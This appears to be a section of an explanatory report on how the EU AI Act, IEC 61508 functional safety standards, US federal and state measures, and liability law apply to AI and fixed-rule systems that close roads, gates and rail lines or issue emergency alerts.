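The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of high-risk AI, including systems that monitor traffic and adjust the lights, pressure sensors in drinking-water networks, and software that predicts sewer overflows affecting drinking water. Their examples of AI that is not high-risk include systems that analyse traffic flow without changing any signals and patrol robots in heating plants that can only detect faults. Software that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is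 also not high-risk, because separate safety systems keep working without it. The same applies to a system that warns an electricity control room of a likely outage, because it only adds to the operator's options.

The list covers emergency dispatch separately, and the draft is stricter there about software that only advises. Software that flags life-threatening calls in a queue is high-risk even though a human call-taker decides what to do, but software that only transcribes calls is not. The technician who spoke to the Valencia inquiry said future systems should group emergency calls into incidents. Such grouping is close to the boundary, and software that also ranked the incidents by urgency would probably be high-risk. A flood forecast falls under the dispatch rule only if it determines when or where to send responders. A model that determined when to warn the public by phone would therefore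 seem to fall outside the rule, although a late warning can lead to as many deaths as a late ambulance.

The infrastructure category is further limited to operators that their government has formally designated as critical under a separate EU directive, so the same closure model could be high-risk on a national motorway but not on a village road. Governments may keep these designations confidential, so a supplier may not know which rules its customer needs to meet. The Commission says the customer can require compliance in the contract without explaining why. The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage by third parties, which seems to leave out software that locks a building against an attacker.

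The EU's draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems are not binding, but Jones Day expects market authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The draft dates from May, before the definition changed in July.

### A flood gate and a traffic model

The flood gate described earlier closes above 3.00 metres and reopens below 2.90, both numbers chosen by an engineer. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that follows fixed, human-written rules without any learning, reasoning or modelling. The gate's software is therefore not AI, and the Act does not apply to it.

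A supplier might train a neural network on years of rainfall, radar readings and past debris flows. The network estimates the probability that debris will reach a road and turns the traffic lights red when the estimate passes 0.5%. It is AI because it derived how to make this estimate from data.

| Question | Flood gate | Traffic model |
|---|---|---|
| Is it AI? | No | Yes |
| Is it a safety component? | The Act's definition does not matter | Yes, it exists to protect drivers |
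| Is the service on the list? | Flood defence is not | Road traffic is |
| Is the operator designated as critical? | Irrelevant | Depends on the government |
| Which rules apply? | Machinery and water law, safety standards | The AI Act, if the operator is designated, as well as older law |

If a neural network replaced the gate's fixed threshold, the gate might still fall outside the high-risk rules. The draft limits road traffic to surface roads, excluding waterways, and water supply to drinking water and waste water, so a storm surge barrier fits neither category. But it lists software that links water levels to the management of locks for road traffic as a high-risk example. A tsunami gate across a harbour road, like those in Iwate, might therefore count as high-risk in Europe, while a larger gate across a canal would not.

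The definition of AI is also unclear in borderline cases. The 2025 guidelines exclude systems whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, and physical simulations that use machine learning only to run faster. A storm surge forecasting system could therefore use machine learning and still not legally count as AI.

So whether the Act applies depends more on the technique a system uses than on the danger it poses. A badly chosen threshold can flood a city just as a badly trained network can. The amending regulation justifies the distinction on the grounds that the high-risk requirements address problems specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and lack of transparency. That is a fair reason for extra rules on trained models, but it leaves the safety of the flood gate to the older law.

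Under the Commission's draft, a system's purpose decides its classification, and human involvement does not change that purpose. A supplier therefore can't avoid the rules by adding a person to the operation of a traffic model. Splitting an AI agent into modules that look harmless on their own doesn't help either, because linked components are assessed as one system under the draft.

A backup might affect whether an AI system is classed as high-risk, because under the draft assessors should consider whether another system could prevent the harm if the AI failed. The supplier of the traffic model could argue that geophones with a fixed threshold already protect the road. But the draft also classes AI that spots overweight loads on weak bridges as high-risk, even though it describes that AI as an additional safeguard, comparable to an emergency button. The two passages are hard to reconcile,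 and the final version will have to specify how much a backup counts.

### When the rules apply, and what happens to railways

The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including road traffic and emergency dispatch, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

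Systems already in use by then must meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. If a supplier sold at least one unit before the deadline, identical units it sells later are also exempt. A private motorway company could therefore run an old road-closure model indefinitely. If retraining that model after it missed a debris flow counted as a significant change, the company would have a reason to delay it.

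Under the amended Act, the high-risk requirements do not apply directly to AI safety components in rail products. Instead, the European Commission's *Article 106* obliges the EU to take those requirements into account when it writes future technical rules for AI on railways. Until it does, existing railway safety law governs a machine-learning system that brakes trains. Metros may be covered by neither the high-risk requirements nor the future railway rules, because the EU's main railway directive does not cover them and the only transport Annex III lists is road traffic.

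The July amendments take a similar approach to machinery, which usually includes motorised gates and barriers. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### What human oversight means in the Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

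- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Nothing on the list requires a person to approve an action beforehand, so a trained model could close a motorway without anyone's confirmation. Sharma and Pursiainen also conclude that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. The one exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face on a station camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border work.

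For closures, the stop button is the hardest item to design. If an operator halts the traffic model, neither turning the lights red nor switching them off is clearly safe, as at Rochefort when a sensor cable breaks. The safest option may be to hand control to a fixed threshold. A tsunami gate stopped halfway is unsafe, so its designer would have to let the operator either reverse it or let it finish closing.

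The duty to keep people aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and does not adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. A supplier can warn about the bias in the manual, but the road authority decides how many screens one person watches at night. The Act does expect operators to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which a regulator can check more easily than awareness.

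### Functional safety standards

The flood gate's software is usually judged against IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment. The standard is voluntary, but a contract or a sector regulator can make it compulsory.

Engineers begin with the risk. Suppose debris would kill somebody on a road about once in 10 years without any closure system, and the owner will tolerate one such accident in 1,000 years. If drivers always obey the lights, the system may fail in at most

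$$\frac{1/1{,}000}{1/10} = 0.01$$

or 1 in 100 of the cases in which the road needs closing. The standard groups such targets into four safety integrity levels, or SILs. For equipment that has to act no more than about once a year, each level sets a range for the average probability of failure on demand. The last column shows how many tests in a row the equipment would have to pass to demonstrate the weaker end of that range with 95% confidence.

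| Level | Permitted failure on demand | Faultless tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | About 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | About 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 30,000 |

The Dutch legal limit for the Maeslant barrier, 1 failure in 100, lies between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Equipment that works continuously, such as train protection, must instead meet a limit on dangerous failures per hour. At SIL 4, the limit is one in 100 million hours, which is more than 11,000 years.

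Nobody tests a gate 3,000 times, so engineers calculate the figure from its parts. If a part develops hidden faults at a rate $\lambda$ and technicians test it at intervals of $T$, a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average. The probability of failure on demand is then roughly

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}$$

A relay that fails unnoticed once in 50 years on average has a 1% chance of being broken when it is needed if it is tested yearly, and about a 0.08% chance if it is tested monthly. More frequent testing can therefore improve a system by a whole level without any change to its design, but an operator who skips the tests loses that improvement.

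The formula does not apply to software, because software does not wear out as a relay does. A programming mistake is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. The standard therefore prescribes how to write software at each level. Developers must specify what the software has to do, trace each part of the code to a requirement, and review and test the code. This is easy for a rule that compares a gauge reading with 3.00 metres.

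A trained model lacks that traceability, because no reviewer can link one of its learned parameters to a requirement such as "close before the debris arrives". The 2010 edition of the standard, which predates today's models, recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

A supplier might instead try to prove the model's reliability by testing it on debris flows. Even at the Illgraben, where debris flows are frequent, observing 300 would take more than 16 years, and any retraining of the model in that time would weaken the proof. Simulated flows would be faster to produce, but the proof would then depend on how closely they matched real ones.

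The practical solution is to give the trained model no credit in the calculation. A fixed rule meets the required level by itself, and the model may only add closures. The 2024 ISO and IEC report on non-AI safety functions, TR 5469, suggests this approach. Sharma and Pursiainen also describe ISO/IEC TS 8200, from the same year, which covers whether people can observe a system, take control of it in time and verify that they can. Both documents help a designer, but a certificate under IEC 61508 still requires the older kind of evidence.

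Under this arrangement, if the model detects danger better than the rule does, the owner gets the benefit in practice but cannot count it towards the legal target, and may have to buy additional conventional sensors that add little.

### United States

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's high-risk rules. The nearest equivalent is a memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21 of April 2025, which binds federal agencies. Under the memo, AI is presumed to be "high-impact" when it serves safety-critical functions in infrastructure such as dams, power grids, emergency services and traffic control. Agencies had until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for such systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, trained operators and suitable human oversight. Where practicable, the system also needs a fail-safe that limits serious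 harm. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, for example if meeting it would increase the overall risk.

The memo does not cover most of the American closures and alerts described in earlier sections, because local bodies such as BART and Kerr County ran them. It could matter for SMART, the FAA's air traffic tool. If the FAA classes SMART as high-impact, the agency should already have the test results and impact assessment that members of Congress requested in the autumn.

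State lawmakers have taken different approaches to AI in critical infrastructure. California's SB 833, a 2025 bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have required state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor AI systems in real time and approve their actions before they took effect. It did not become law that year. Montana passed its Right to Compute Act in 2025, mainly to protect people's freedom to own and use computing power. The act also requires anyone who deploys AI to control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy that considers recognised guidance, such as the framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It lets the deployer decide how much human control to have.

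### Should a person have to approve?

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that people are still better than trained models at interpreting unfamiliar situations and making moral judgements, which is part of the case for a rule like California's. A closure can also confine people or cut them off from hospital, and there is a democratic argument that someone who can be dismissed or voted out should order it. Finally, an inspector can easily check whether someone approved an action, but would find it much harder to check whether oversight was "proportionate".

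Against this, approval takes time that some closures do not have, and a law that demands it only for AI can make the better detector the worse choice. Suppose a fixed threshold misses 5% of debris flows and acts at once. A trained model misses only 2%, but the law requires a person to approve each closure, and one approval in ten comes too late. The model then fails to close the road in

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.9 \approx 12\%$$

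of debris flows, more than twice as often as the cruder rule. A sensible operator would keep the old threshold, and drivers would lose the benefit of the better detector.

The laws and proposals settle this conflict in different ways.

| Measure | Must a person approve a closure? | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, but people must be able to override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 to listed uses |
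| US memo M-25-21 | No, but agencies must provide suitable oversight | Deadline for agencies was April 2026 |
| California SB 833 | Yes | Did not become law in 2025 |
| Montana's 2025 act | No, the deployer writes a policy | Law |

The EU's oversight rule is the most workable for closures because it lets the degree of oversight vary with risk and context. A system can brake trains in an earthquake without human approval, and the operator can still require approval to reopen the line. But the supplier and the operator decide how much oversight is enough, and both save money by choosing less. A legislature that prefers California's approach could avoid most of the danger by exempting closures where the warning time is shorter than the time people took to respond in tests, and requiring approval for the rest.

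### Who answers for a wrong closure

Courts have rarely ruled on closures triggered by software. Inquiries provide more detail, but investigators look for causes rather than legal fault. After the British power dip of 2019, Siemens accepted that its trains should not have needed a technician to restart, which suggested a problem with its design. After the Washington Metro collision, the NTSB pointed largely to the operator, whose technicians did not know about a test that could have exposed the faulty circuit. US law bars claimants from using the NTSB's conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages.

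Court rulings on human failures to prepare give some idea of how courts might treat an operator. In the 2011 tsunami, 74 children from Okawa Elementary School in Ishinomaki, Japan, died after teachers kept them near the school for most of the time available. The city's hazard map had put the school outside the flood zone, but in 2018 the Sendai High Court held the city and the prefecture liable because officials should have questioned the map and prepared a proper evacuation plan. Japan's Supreme Court let the judgment stand a year later. By the same reasoning, an operator could not defend a missed closure merely by showing that the reading stayed below an official threshold.

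American courts are more protective of officials who make policy choices. Residents of New Orleans sued the federal government, arguing that its engineers had let a shipping channel erode, which worsened the flooding in Hurricane Katrina. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected the claims because the law shields the government from liability for decisions that involve policy judgement. Setting a closure threshold involves that kind of judgement, because it means weighing delays against deaths. A federal official who set the threshold would probably be safe from a suit, but a technician's failure to repair the gauge would be harder to defend as policy.

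The EU's new Product Liability Directive will set stricter rules for vendors. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person injured by a defective closure system will have to prove that the system was defective and caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. The vendor could argue that the operator set the closure threshold, so who pays may depend on contracts and change logs.

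The directive covers injury and damage to property but not the cost of a delay, so drivers held up for an hour by a false closure have no claim under it. The product chapter of the European Commission's draft on the AI Act counts false positives as failures, but it likewise does not regard inconvenience or purely financial loss as endangering anyone. A vendor or operator therefore risks far more from a missed closure than from a false one, and can reduce that risk by lowering the threshold for closing, which subjects the public to more false closures.

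False closures can lead to lawsuits when they hurt someone. Four students sued Omnilert over a false gun alert at Kenwood High School, alleging that police held them at gunpoint. Their case may show how a court divides responsibility among the vendor whose software raised the alert, the reviewers who cancelled it and the principal who reported it anyway. In Valencia, where the alert came too late, the investigating judge is examining the officials who had the power to send it, and nobody has yet stood trial.
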